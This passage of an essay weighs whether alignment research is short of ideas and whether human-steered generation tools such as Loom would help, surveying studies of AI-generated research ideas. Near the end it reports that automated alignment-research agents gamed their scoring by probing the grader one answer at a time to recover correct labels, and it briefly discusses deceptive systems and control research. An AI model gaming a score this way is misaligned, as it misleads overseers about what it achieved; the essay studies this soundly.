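The term comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who used "paradigm" to mean the assumptions a field shares about which theories to use, which problems are interesting and how to judge a solution. Complexity theory, which sorts problems by how hard they are to compute, has a paradigm. Someone trained in it knows the few kinds of result a new paper might contain, such as a faster algorithm or a proof that no faster one exists, and can see how the result fits the field's larger aim.

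Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents, says in its short definition *Pre-paradigmatic* that alignment researchers broadly agree on a cluster of problems but have no agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. It therefore describes many of its own research problems as looking for definitions. Another writer takes "pre-paradigmatic" to mean that researchers haven't settled what counts as good work, and expects them eventually to throw away more than 80% of what they have produced.

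Some people dislike the term. One critic points out that Kuhn's ideas have little clear empirical support beyond his own case studies. The critic adds that Kuhn mostly wrote about sciences that aim at discovery, whereas alignment researchers want to build an AI system that is good for humanity.

Even if alignment research lacks a paradigm, that doesn't show it is short of ideas. Kuhn thought that a science without a paradigm typically has many competing theories, many unsorted facts, and no shared way of choosing between the theories. If ten researchers have ten frameworks and no agreed test, an eleventh framework won't help them much. The field may then seem short of ideas when it is short of judgement, because either shortage slows progress.

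A little evidence suggests that alignment researchers lack shared standards. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that mainstream AI research has public benchmarks and reproducibility checks, while alignment has nothing adequate for its harder task of showing that a system will *not* do something. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim.

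The sample was ten papers, so the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie also coded the papers alone and had no capabilities papers to compare them with. Capabilities papers might cite such checks just as rarely, since a paper that announces a new result can hardly cite a replication of it.

### "Random ideas"

John Wentworth, who works on a mathematical theory of concepts, criticised AI tools for alignment research in early 2023. He imagined a tool builder showing him a language model wrapped to babble ideas, and replied, "If ever there was a thing we’re not bottlenecked on, it’s random ideas." A better programming tool would be useful, he said, but coding an experiment takes hours to days, while working out which experiment would be useful takes weeks to months. A theorem prover would sometimes be handy, but most of his work is finding the right mathematical definition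 or measure for an informal problem, and he can't use a prover to find out how close a failed definition came.

Owen's interviewees described almost the reverse, with quick hypotheses and slow implementation. If Wentworth spent 30 working days choosing an experiment, 3 days coding it and no time on anything else, a tool that did all the coding would make him 1.1 times as fast. A tool that halved the time he spends choosing would make him about 1.8 times as fast. His case is therefore good evidence for the second premise, since he is short of good ideas about what to test or define. But he rejects the next premise, that a generator would supply those ideas.

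He explains why in the comments. Alignment researchers already know many constraints a solution has to meet and obstacles it has to overcome, and the overwhelming majority of generated ideas fail all of them. Another commenter gave a rough mathematical version, in which the number of random ideas needed grows exponentially with the number of constraints. For example, suppose a good idea has to meet ten independent constraints and a random idea has an even chance of meeting each. Only 1 in 1,024 random ideas would meet all ten, and a batch of 50 would have less than a 5% chance of containing one.

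This objection is stronger against a list of finished ideas than against Loom, where a person chooses at every step. Suppose the user develops the same idea in ten steps, each settling one constraint. At each step they generate five continuations and keep one that passes. This also takes 50 continuations, but it succeeds about 73% of the time. Real constraints can rarely be settled one per step, and some only show up once an idea is complete. The user also has to know the constraints. If they recognise only five of the ten and choose at random at the other steps, the chance of success falls below 3%.

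Wentworth would agree about the user. A commenter asked whether he would rather have another researcher start a new paradigm or help with his existing work. He said he mainly wanted someone who understood the problem and its constraints, and that among such people he preferred those with their own research programme. He therefore values new directions, but only from people who can tell which ones are hopeless.

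The same commenter suggested that the field might need "randomer ideas" rather than more ideas. When asked for really unusual business ideas in a quick test, ChatGPT had produced slightly wacky versions of existing ones. Wentworth accepted that the models of the time failed to generate even new *bad* ideas. Kees and janus might have expected this result from a tuned chatbot.

Another commenter defended Loom by name, but admitted to not having tried working this way. The commenter argued that people tend to keep thinking in the same direction, and that a model's loosely related suggestions could help them change direction more sharply while still doing all the thinking themselves. This might make brainstorming easier without greatly raising productivity, and the commenter worried that it could also draw a researcher towards ideas that merely sound right.

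### Who should build the tools

Wentworth's larger complaint was that most of the tool builders had almost no experience of the hard problems, such as AI systems that deceive their overseers or optimise what people measure instead of what they want. He suspected that many had turned to tools to avoid those problems. He compared them to founders who want to sell equipment to biologists but have never worked in a laboratory, and guessed that such inexperience would make a really useful product about ten times less likely. He advised them to do alignment research first and build tools later.

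One commenter thought a reduction of 30–80% more likely than 90%. Most products that speed up research, such as literature search and spreadsheets, are general-purpose, and their makers weren't experts in every field that uses them. But the commenter couldn't think of any product that had tripled anyone's research output. To test a claim that a tool does this, they suggested asking whether you would rather work nine hours without it or three hours with it.

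A tool builder replied to Wentworth and mostly agreed. The builder had released a dataset of alignment writing and surveyed researchers about the tools they wanted, then spent six months on alignment research to gain experience, but didn't think that was enough. The builder planned to keep doing research while building tools, and to use the bottlenecks encountered along the way to decide what to build. The goal was to make researchers at least ten times as fast, or to enable particular breakthroughs. Wentworth thought a doubling was plausible and 5–10 times was optimistic, because a person still has to do the most important thinking.

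The complaint about inexperience applies less to Loom than to most such tools, because janus built it for personal use and was already thinking about alignment. But Wentworth himself wanted a different kind of tool, one that displays what strong researchers keep track of in their heads, such as a running example or the most important constraints. This would improve a researcher's judgement of ideas without producing more of them.

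Several people in the discussion did like the idea of a model suggesting existing mathematics for a problem. One commenter felt held back by not knowing enough mathematics to find the right tools, and cited alignment theorists who had worked out a good deal of mathematics from scratch and later found it in the literature. Another person objected that the theorists' version was more general, but agreed that an AI tool for finding such mathematics would be very useful. Alignment research is short of ideas of this kind, and a model trained on a wide range of texts is well placed to help if the researcher can check whether the mathematics fits.

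### What alignment researchers work on

Wentworth is a theorist, unlike most alignment researchers. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts about 800 papers, posts and other links into some 70 research agendas, and labels most of the agendas by approach. "Engineering" means repeatedly adjusting a system's outputs, "behavioural" means studying how outputs depend on inputs, and "cognitive" means studying the algorithms inside a system. "Maths/philosophy" means supplying concepts for the other three. The review gives no overall shares, so the following figures come from a count of 60 labelled agendas.

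| Approach | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Engineering | 11 |
| Behavioural | 14 |
| Cognitive | 18 |
| A mixture of these three | 13 |
| Maths/philosophy, alone or with another approach | 3 |
| Varies | 1 |

Three out of 60 understates the share of conceptual work, because Arb Research labels the theory of agents and Wentworth's theory of concepts as cognitive instead. Nine of the 60 agendas, or 15%, are in the review's theory section. But agendas also differ greatly in size. The largest is adjusting models after their initial training, which the review calls iterative alignment, and the equivalent of more than 500 full-time people work on it.

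Theory looks smaller still at the main machine learning conferences. Another group had a language model classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three of them from 2019 to 2026. It counted 2,328 as AI safety papers, of which 657 were about interpretability, 457 about training models to be aligned and only 27 about the theory of agents. Theorists often publish on forums instead, so this count probably misses much of their work.

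*Cyborgism* describes alignment research as wordy and out of contact with reality, but it exempts interpretability, which by these figures makes up more than a quarter of the safety papers at the conferences. Kees and janus were describing the kind of alignment research they knew best, and their description fits only a small part of the published field.

But published work may be a poor guide to what the field needs. According to its *Methodology* page, the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that somebody can already write a paper about. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), Wentworth argues that most safety researchers choose problems because they are easy and neglect the ones that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives. If he is right, theory is a small part of the field partly because few people have a promising way to start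 on it.

### How much the work depends on powerful models

In 2026 another researcher examined whether progress in AI safety depends on progress in capabilities. The researcher took 521 safety papers and posts from 2019 to 2025 from three editions of the Arb Research review and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rate them on a four-point scale; 477 of them received a rating. The ratings were meant to show whether the authors *needed* a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, for their main result, not just whether they used one.

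| What the main result needed | Papers and posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 59 | 12.4% |
| Only a model behind the frontier | 248 | 52.0% |
| Only a model behind the frontier, though stronger ones helped considerably | 157 | 32.9% |
| A frontier model | 13 | 2.7% |

For instance, one method for making models more robust worked on Llama-2-7B, a small model well behind the frontier when the paper came out. By contrast, OpenAI needed o1, then among the best models available, for its work on training a model to reason about safety rules before answering.

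Areas differ widely in how much they depend on strong models. All 43 theory papers and 86.5% of the 104 interpretability papers are in the first two rows. Research that tests how models behave and research on AI control depend more on strong models, and 8.9% of control papers needed a frontier model. This makes sense for control, because researchers can't learn much about containing a dangerous system from one too weak to get around their precautions. Among the most cited quarter of all papers, 7.3% needed a frontier model.

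The researcher checked only ten ratings by hand. Five matched exactly, and the other five were one point off, all on the boundary between the second and third rows. The researcher also re-rated a sample of 100 papers with instructions that favored finding dependence, and even then only 5% were rated as needing a frontier model.

A bigger problem is that the sample contains only finished, public work. Researchers without access to a frontier model will mostly choose projects that don't require one, and AI companies may keep private the research that depends most on these models. The scale also doesn't measure compute, since an experiment can use a great deal of it without needing a frontier model.

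Still, the results make it hard to argue that lack of access to the best models holds back most alignment research, but they don't show that a shortage of ideas does. The researcher thinks the results are consistent with a backlog of feasible safety research that needs people's time more than better models. If so, those areas are short of labour, and more ideas would add to the backlog.

### Cheap execution and research taste

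AI has since made much of that labour cheaper. In March 2026, Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, advised his team, which both does and funds alignment research, on which kinds of work AI would take over. He distinguished four:

- **Specified execution**, such as running an experiment from a clear plan. He expected AI to do nearly all of this within 6–12 months.
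- **Open-ended technical work**, such as designing a test for a new behaviour. Models were improving quickly here, but unevenly.
- **Formalisation**, or turning a vague worry into a precise question. An example is defining deceptive alignment (a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims) well enough to be sure that a test detects it.
- **Strategic judgement**, such as deciding what the field should work on. He suspected that AI would automate this last.

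Africa thought most of his team's agendas were stuck at formalisation. For three of the five, the team said it hadn't found the right precise questions. A model could propose twenty formalisations for a person to evaluate, which is very close to human-steered text generation. He expected this kind of help to roughly double progress on such work, but he didn't expect AI to replace the person's judgement within 18 months.

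That is an informed guess, and he describes the quantitative evidence on formalisation as thin. He also expected AI to carry out well-defined mathematics 6–12 months later than experimental work. At the time, the best model solved 37.5% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. QbitAI reported that by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. If proofs are becoming easier to produce that quickly, theorists have even more reason to worry about whether they are proving the right thing.

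His main conclusion is that research taste becomes more valuable as projects take less effort to carry out. Suppose 30% of the projects picked by a researcher with good taste succeed, compared with 10% for an average researcher. The researcher with good taste would have 0.8 more successes a year on average if each finished four projects, and ten more if each finished fifty.

But when ideas take little effort to test, researchers can also make up for poor taste by trying more of them. If a team needs only one method that works, the average researcher has a 34% chance of finding one within a year with four attempts, and a more than 99% chance with fifty. The extra attempts help only if the researcher can recognise a success. Africa reports that a colleague similarly thinks brute force partly replaces intuition in machine learning experiments, but not in theoretical computer science, where it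 is hard to check whether an abstraction captures the original problem. Africa's conclusion is therefore most convincing for formalisation and theory.

A shortage of taste is different from a shortage of ideas, and alignment research may have other limits that more of either would not remove. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, criticises the assumption that alignment research will speed up in step with AI capabilities. Some forecasters have inferred from this assumption that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6–12 months. The paper argues that useful automated alignment research depends on building institutional capacity, and that structural barriers limit it more than a lack of intelligence does.

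The paper is about automated research, so it doesn't directly test whether human researchers lack ideas today. But the independent checks that Navaie found missing are a plausible example of such capacity. Replications need funding, staff and access to the models, which a more capable model or a larger tree of suggestions wouldn't provide.

### Which parts are ideation-bound

The main areas of alignment research look roughly like this.

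| Area | What seems scarcest | Ideation-bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of agents and concepts | The right definitions, and people who can recognise them | Yes |
| Turning worries into testable questions | The same | Yes |
| Supervising systems that people can't check alone | Some theory, and ways round practical problems | Partly |
| Interpretability | Mostly researchers' time | Mostly not |
| Behavioural tests and AI control | Engineering, and sometimes access to strong models | Mostly not |
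| Adjusting and filtering models and their training data | Engineering and labour | No |

The rating in the first row is the most certain. Theorists need little compute, Wehner rates alignment theory among the areas that depend most on insight, and both Dovetail and Wentworth describe the search for definitions as central to their work. For supervision, Africa cites Google DeepMind's research on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a judge. This research has moved slowly, despite a strong team with access to automation, because unexpected problems kept appearing. The ratings in the last three rows are less certain because they rest mostly on what researchers have managed to publish.

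Projects in the lower rows also need good ideas, but only occasionally. For example, before a team can test models for deception, somebody has to decide what would count as deception. The team might find twenty generated definitions useful for an afternoon, then not need any more for months.

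## Whether generated ideas are good, and who can tell

Twenty generated definitions of deception help a team only if at least one is good and somebody on the team can tell which. The third premise of the case for Loom assumes both. The premise is that human-steered text generation gives researchers more good ideas and works about as well in alignment as in capabilities. The best-known evidence on the quality of generated ideas comes from two experiments at Stanford University, which followed ideas from proposal to finished project.

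### Ratings before and after the work

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one research idea each within ten days. Every idea proposed a new way of prompting a language model, on one of seven topics such as mathematics, coding and safety. An automated system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied a second idea on the same topic for each human one. The system retrieved papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, dropped near-duplicates and ranked the rest by having the model compare them in pairs. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, so that reviewers couldn't identify its source from the prose, and 79 researchers reviewed the proposals blind.

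The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the experts' ideas. They may also have rated the AI ideas as slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to be sure. For a third group of proposals, one author picked the best AI ideas by hand instead of relying on the system's ranking. Only 17 of those 49 ideas were also selected by the ranking. This is the closest the study came to human steering, though the author only chose among ideas and never redirected the model.

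A novel idea may still not work, so Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out one of the ideas each. Experts had written 19 of the ideas and the AI system 24. Each researcher received a random idea from their preferred topics without being told its source. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method, and spent 103 hours on average. Each wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers judged the papers and code blind.

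| Average rating (1–10) | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The overall rating of the AI ideas fell by 1.98 points and that of the experts' ideas by 0.63. The AI ideas fell significantly further on all four ratings and finished below the experts' ideas on each, but those final differences aren't statistically significant when each idea counts once. So the AI ideas clearly lost their lead, but they may not have been worse. In most cases, ratings before the work only weakly predicted ratings after it, and the AI ideas that reviewers had found most exciting tended to be among the less exciting once somebody had tried them.

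When people choose the most impressive item from a large pile, it is usually somewhat worse than it looks. In the earlier bell-curve example, the correlation between an idea's appeal and its real value is 0.5. The most appealing of 5 ideas is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean in appeal and 0.58 above it in value. For the most appealing of 200, roughly the number left per topic after the Stanford system dropped duplicates, the averages are 2.75 and 1.37. The larger pile yields a better idea, but also a bigger gap between how good the idea looks and how good it is. This example matches the experiment only loosely, because there a model ranked the ideas and people rated them. Still, someone who searches a large tree in Loom should expect a similar gap.

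These experiments are only indirect evidence about Loom, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind today's models and no person steered it while it wrote. Steering might have improved the ideas, since a researcher could have stopped an infeasible plan after one paragraph, but it might also have made them worse if the researcher kept choosing text that only sounded good. Only 6 of the 43 projects were about safety, which is far too few to compare alignment with other research.

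### Newer models

More recent results suggest that models still write better proposals than they can justify. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the research literature up to the end of 2025, then compared them with papers that researchers published in the same four areas of computer science in 2026. On their measure of matching ideas, the proposals scored about 18% as high against the human papers as those papers scored against one another. Proposals often addressed the same problem as a human paper but rarely proposed the same approach.

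A low match can be fine for someone who wants a fresh framing rather than an idea the field was about to have anyway. So Zhong and colleagues also asked eleven reviewers to rate 96 proposals and 96 of the human papers without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals scored only 4 points lower than the papers on presentation but 20 points lower on expected success. Proposals that resembled no human paper had the lowest expected success, at 47 points compared with 54 for the other proposals, so most of them were probably not overlooked opportunities.

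The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models. The human papers reported already finished work, and none of the six models was among the strongest available. The reviews were also barely blind, since 86% of the reviews of AI proposals correctly labelled them as AI-generated. Even so, one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored slightly above the human papers on soundness and well above them on contribution. It scored 9 points below them on expected success, which is much the same weakness as in the Stanford experiments.

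Models can choose experiments far more efficiently when they know how the work will be scored. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set eight machine learning tasks in which a model or a human expert decided which experiments to run and a separate coding agent ran them. Measured in computing time, Claude Opus 5.5 reached comparable scores 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt at each task. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also tested two older models without showing them how the work would be scored. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the best expert attempt fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the other model's fell by a similar proportion.

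With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant, and the experts in the comparison had been able to see their scores. But the falls suggest that capabilities researchers, too, would get less from a model on problems without a clear measure of success. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new inventions in 540 of the models' final submissions and found none. The human experts didn't invent anything either, so the tasks may not have required invention.

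### How different the suggestions are

Generating many ideas adds little value if they are all nearly the same. In the 2024 Stanford experiment, only about 5% of the 4,000 ideas per topic remained after near-duplicates were removed, even though the prompt listed the earlier titles and asked the model to avoid repeating them. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that several models kept proposing to bridge or combine existing lines of work, while human papers took a wider range of approaches. Outside research, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that AI also reduced the diversity of ideas for new products.

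Kees and janus blamed tuning for this sameness, and later evidence supports them. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of small open models whose developers released copies from each stage of training. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning. Across 15 tasks, two fully tuned versions kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety. By another measure, the base model's 16 answers amounted to about 3.4 distinct ones, and a tuned model's to about 1.8. For stories, the number fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

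Some of the lost variety was mistakes. Correct answers becoming more alike accounted for only 38% of the loss on one set of programming problems, but 83% on a test of following instructions. The tuned models also wrote better stories, according to a judge model that preferred them to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

The results on school mathematics are more encouraging for Loom. The base model solved 56% of the problems on a single attempt, and a tuned model solved 93%. But given 16 attempts, every model found the right answer at least once on 94–97% of the problems. So the base model could do nearly as well as the tuned one if somebody knew which of its 16 answers to keep, and that is easy to find out in school mathematics.

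An older experiment comes closer to how people use Loom. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) had 38 writers produce 300 short essays, some alone, some with GPT-3 as a base model and some with InstructGPT, a tuned version. Whenever a writer asked for help, the interface offered five continuations. Each model wrote about a third of the text in the essays it was used for. Compared with essays people wrote alone, those written with InstructGPT resembled one another more and made fewer distinct points, while those written with the base model didn't differ significantly.

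The base model avoided the loss of variety, but it didn't make the writers' ideas more varied than they would have been without it. Kees and janus hoped for more than that. But the writers had no practice at steering a model and were writing 15-minute essays on topics for students, so janus might well have gotten different results.

Researchers may not need a base model to get variety. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking a tuned model to answer as a range of different people restored most of the variety in its first ideas, though not quite to the human level. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) found that telling a model to move away from the obvious answer works well for how little compute it takes. Researchers could also have a base model and a tuned model generate the text together, as in *Optimizing Diversity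 and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025). Capabilities researchers can use all of these methods too.

### Whether safety researchers agree

Variety only helps someone who can choose well. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how much safety researchers agree about which proposals are good. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for empirical safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience did the scoring, and four of them scored each proposal. When two researchers compared proposals for the same question, they preferred the same one 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

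Agreement improved when the researchers discussed their scores in pairs, reaching 68% among judgements they felt strongly about afterwards. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores clearly differed, including pairs on different questions, and estimated agreement on the final set at 77%.

These figures give a rough idea of how reliable one researcher's choice is. Suppose one of two proposals really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability p. Two researchers then agree with probability p² + (1−p)². Agreement of 53% implies p is about 62%, and agreement of 68% implies p is 80%. The true values of p could be lower, because researchers who share a mistaken belief will also agree.

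Recordings of the discussions suggest that in 23% of cases they disagreed mainly because they had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal. An experiment might settle the first kind of disagreement and careful reading might settle the third, but neither would settle what makes a proposal important.

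The same team, Baig and colleagues, had earlier tried something closer to human-steered generation. They generated 40 proposals on AI control, chose the two they thought best, made minor edits and entered them in a real selection round for a research fellowship, where the judges took them for human work. One finished 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Two proposals are only an anecdote, but they suggest that even people who study research judgement can struggle to pick out good ideas.

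Models can't yet replace people in choosing among ideas. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' final preferences 60% of the time, and almost all the others were close to chance. *Ideation Arena* (2026), which used more than 6,000 expert comparisons, also found that model judges often disagree with people, especially about feasibility. In *HindSight* (2026), ideas that a model rated as more novel were less likely to resemble papers published later.

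None of this is specific to alignment. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) took ideas that researchers in machine learning and language processing had carried out, and compared them with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. In 10 of 26 pairs, a judge that saw only the text preferred the untested version. The Stanford reviewers were also poor at predicting which ideas would hold up. People in both alignment and capabilities research seem to be bad at judging a proposal by reading it, so the more important difference between the fields is what happens afterwards.

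### What happens to a bad idea

A bad idea for making a model more capable often fails as soon as somebody tries it. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models propose changes to two training methods and built software that coded and tested the proposals automatically. The models generated 50 or 80 ideas at a time and saw the results before proposing more. Within ten rounds, they raised a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best result from students on a Stanford course. They also cut the time for another training task from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the best human solution took only 2.1. The researchers didn't need to know in advance which ideas were good, because a bad one wasted only a single run.

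Alignment researchers often have no such test. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) call a task "crisp" if success can be verified and experts reliably agree on the answer, and "fuzzy" if the criteria are unclear. The distinction resembles Carlsmith's way of sorting research by how people evaluate it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment because researchers can't measure what they most care about. Nobody can safely give a powerful system the chance to cause a disaster to see whether it does. Researchers instead study substitutes, such as honesty tests and weaker models, and then have to judge how much these reveal about the system they are worried about.

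Most sciences can recover from bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the ether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to give up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues don't think alignment researchers can rely on this process, because they might discover a mistake only when a deployed system fails.

Bowkis and colleagues warn that ideas from one model may share a hidden assumption, which makes them poor checks on one another. They are writing about AI agents that do alignment research, but the warning also applies to Loom. Suppose a research team thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or secretly hostile. A safe system passes every test, and a hostile one has a 50% chance of passing each test. If the system passes ten independent tests, the chance that it is hostile falls to about 0.1%. But if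 all ten tests rest on the same assumption, so that a hostile system passes either all of them or none, passing ten is no more informative than passing one, and the chance falls only to about 33%. A team that used one model to think of all ten tests might not notice that they share an assumption.

Before *Cyborgism* came out, janus discussed a related danger with a reader in the comments on *Simulators*. The reader imagined a tool that makes alignment research ten times faster in directions that look promising but lead nowhere, and only twice as fast in directions that lead to solutions. In principle this would still help, because everyone could spend less time on the fast directions and more on the useful ones. But researchers who chose the fast directions would seem much more productive, and their rapid progress would look like evidence that they had chosen well.

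A tool that speeds up all research could still slow a field down. Suppose it makes work on dead ends go ten times as fast and useful work go twice as fast, and researchers who used to divide their time equally between the two now divide it in proportion to those speedups. They would spend 83% of their time on dead ends and 17% on useful work. Because useful work goes twice as fast, they would get as much of it done as they used to in 33% of their time. They used to spend 50%, so real progress falls by a third. With this doubling in speed, the tool does harm whenever the share of time spent on useful work falls by more than half.

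The reader said this effect was plausible, but didn't claim that any tool has it. Useful directions might require ways of thinking that are rare in a model's training data, and the model would then help least where people most need help. janus called the concerns "extremely valid" and didn't think anyone could yet rule them out. But janus also pointed out that any way of doing research can mislead people like this, including posting work often for feedback or trying to formalize everything.

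janus hoped to reduce the risk by using the model to extend a person's own thinking, rather than to produce finished work for a person to approve. The user would then see each step and have more chances to notice a mistake. janus also wanted users to allow for how fluent AI-assisted writing sounds, and planned to avoid training on human ratings. These precautions seem sensible, but they rely on the user noticing that something is wrong. A capabilities researcher can be misled in the same way, but is more likely to find out when the experiment fails.

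### The speedup without the judging

Separating generation from judgement greatly changes the earlier example in which alignment gained so much. There, having ideas took 60% of the time in an alignment project and 10% in a capabilities project, and a tool made that stage three times as fast. But suppose that only 20 of alignment's 60 percentage points go on generating ideas, and the other 40 on working out which are any good. If the tool speeds up only the generating, alignment's speedup falls from 1.67 to

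1/(0.8 + 0.2/3) ≈ 1.15

| What the tool speeds up | Alignment | Capabilities | Differential speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole idea stage in both fields | 1.67 | 1.07 | 1.56 |
| Generating only, a third of the idea stage in both fields | 1.15 | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| Generating only, but in capabilities experiments do all the judging | 1.15 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| The same, and judging takes a third longer in alignment | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.93 |

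In the last row, the extra suggestions raise the time spent on judging from 40 to about 53 points, which cancels all the time alignment researchers saved. Capabilities research then gains more, even though alignment researchers still spend twice as much of their time generating ideas as capabilities researchers do. The two speedups would be equal if judging time rose by only a sixth.

These shares, like the earlier ones, are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. None of the studies above gave alignment researchers and capabilities researchers the same tool and compared how much it helped them. Such a study would take a lot of work. The 43 people who carried out the Stanford ideas spent about 4,400 hours in total on one comparison within one field. To compare two fields, researchers would need groups with and without the tool in each, and a way to tell which of the alignment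 ideas were good.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Another commenter on *Simulators* was less worried about bad ideas that look good, arguing that solutions to most interesting problems are much easier to check than to find. This is often true in mathematics. Bowkis and colleagues give proving a mathematical result as an example of a crisp task.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a good test of what AI can do for a problem that lacks ideas. Computers had checked it in an enormous number of cases without bringing a proof much closer. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter *Understanding AI*, 2026). Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted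 by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The day after its release, following several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein used his own computer checks to confirm the result, as well as a 76,000-line version from 25 November (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

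So a shortage of ideas doesn't prevent AI from solving a problem, and a person who guides a model can contribute to the solution. This case is considerably stronger evidence for the third premise than anything janus got from GPT-3. But Alpöge worked with a much more powerful model, which by his own account overtook him towards the end, so we can infer little from the case about choosing among short continuations from a base model.

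Alpöge's success also depended on a check that most alignment ideas don't have. A computer could check the proof, so nobody had to read its 17 million lines or rate them for novelty and excitement to find out whether it was right. An equally long argument that an AI system is safe would be of little use unless somebody had first defined "safe" in a form a computer can check. Even then, people would have to judge whether that definition captured what they cared about. Bernhard Riemann stated his conjecture precisely enough for others to try to prove it. The theorists who offered prizes for two problems about natural latents did the same for a small part of alignment, so Lean could check the solutions. But for theorists such as Wentworth, finding the right statement is most of the work.

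## What happens when AI companies automate idea generation

Kees and janus proposed human steering partly because they feared automated research assistants, which AI companies have since built. These assistants are agents, language models that can also operate a computer, so they can propose an idea, write the code, run the experiment and use the result to decide what to try next. The *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026 reports that AI systems already propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

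Automating idea generation could remove much of the benefit of a tool like Loom. If agents can find out on their own which ideas work, a person who reads every suggestion mostly slows them down. A company can also switch the same agents between alignment and capabilities research from one week to the next.

### A weak model that teaches a stronger one

Leike hoped in 2022 to build an automated alignment researcher, and he helped build one that Anthropic announced in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, say they have far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them. At least their part of the field is short of labour, and they built the agents to relieve that shortage.

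The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision. If AI systems become smarter than people, people will have to train them using judgements that are sometimes wrong. In the experiment, a small language model stood in for the people. It judged which of two chat replies was better, and a larger model learned from its judgements. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the larger model achieved:

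performance gap recovered = (a − w)/(c − w)

Here w is the small model's accuracy, a is the larger model's accuracy after learning from the small model's answers, and c is the larger model's accuracy after learning from correct answers instead. If w is 60% and c is 80%, for example, a score of 0.23 means the larger model reached 64.6%, and 0.97 means it reached 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, because they could invent new methods while the two researchers tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some worked out correct answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted this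 or the agents' other tricks.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports that the best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The next-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened the results on code. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and found no significant improvement. This was a simple test of only one idea, but the failure isn't surprising, because the agents had developed their methods on one dataset and two small models.

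Anthropic says that it chose this problem because it was unusually easy to automate, and that most alignment problems have no single objective measure of success.

### Ten failures that already had benchmarks

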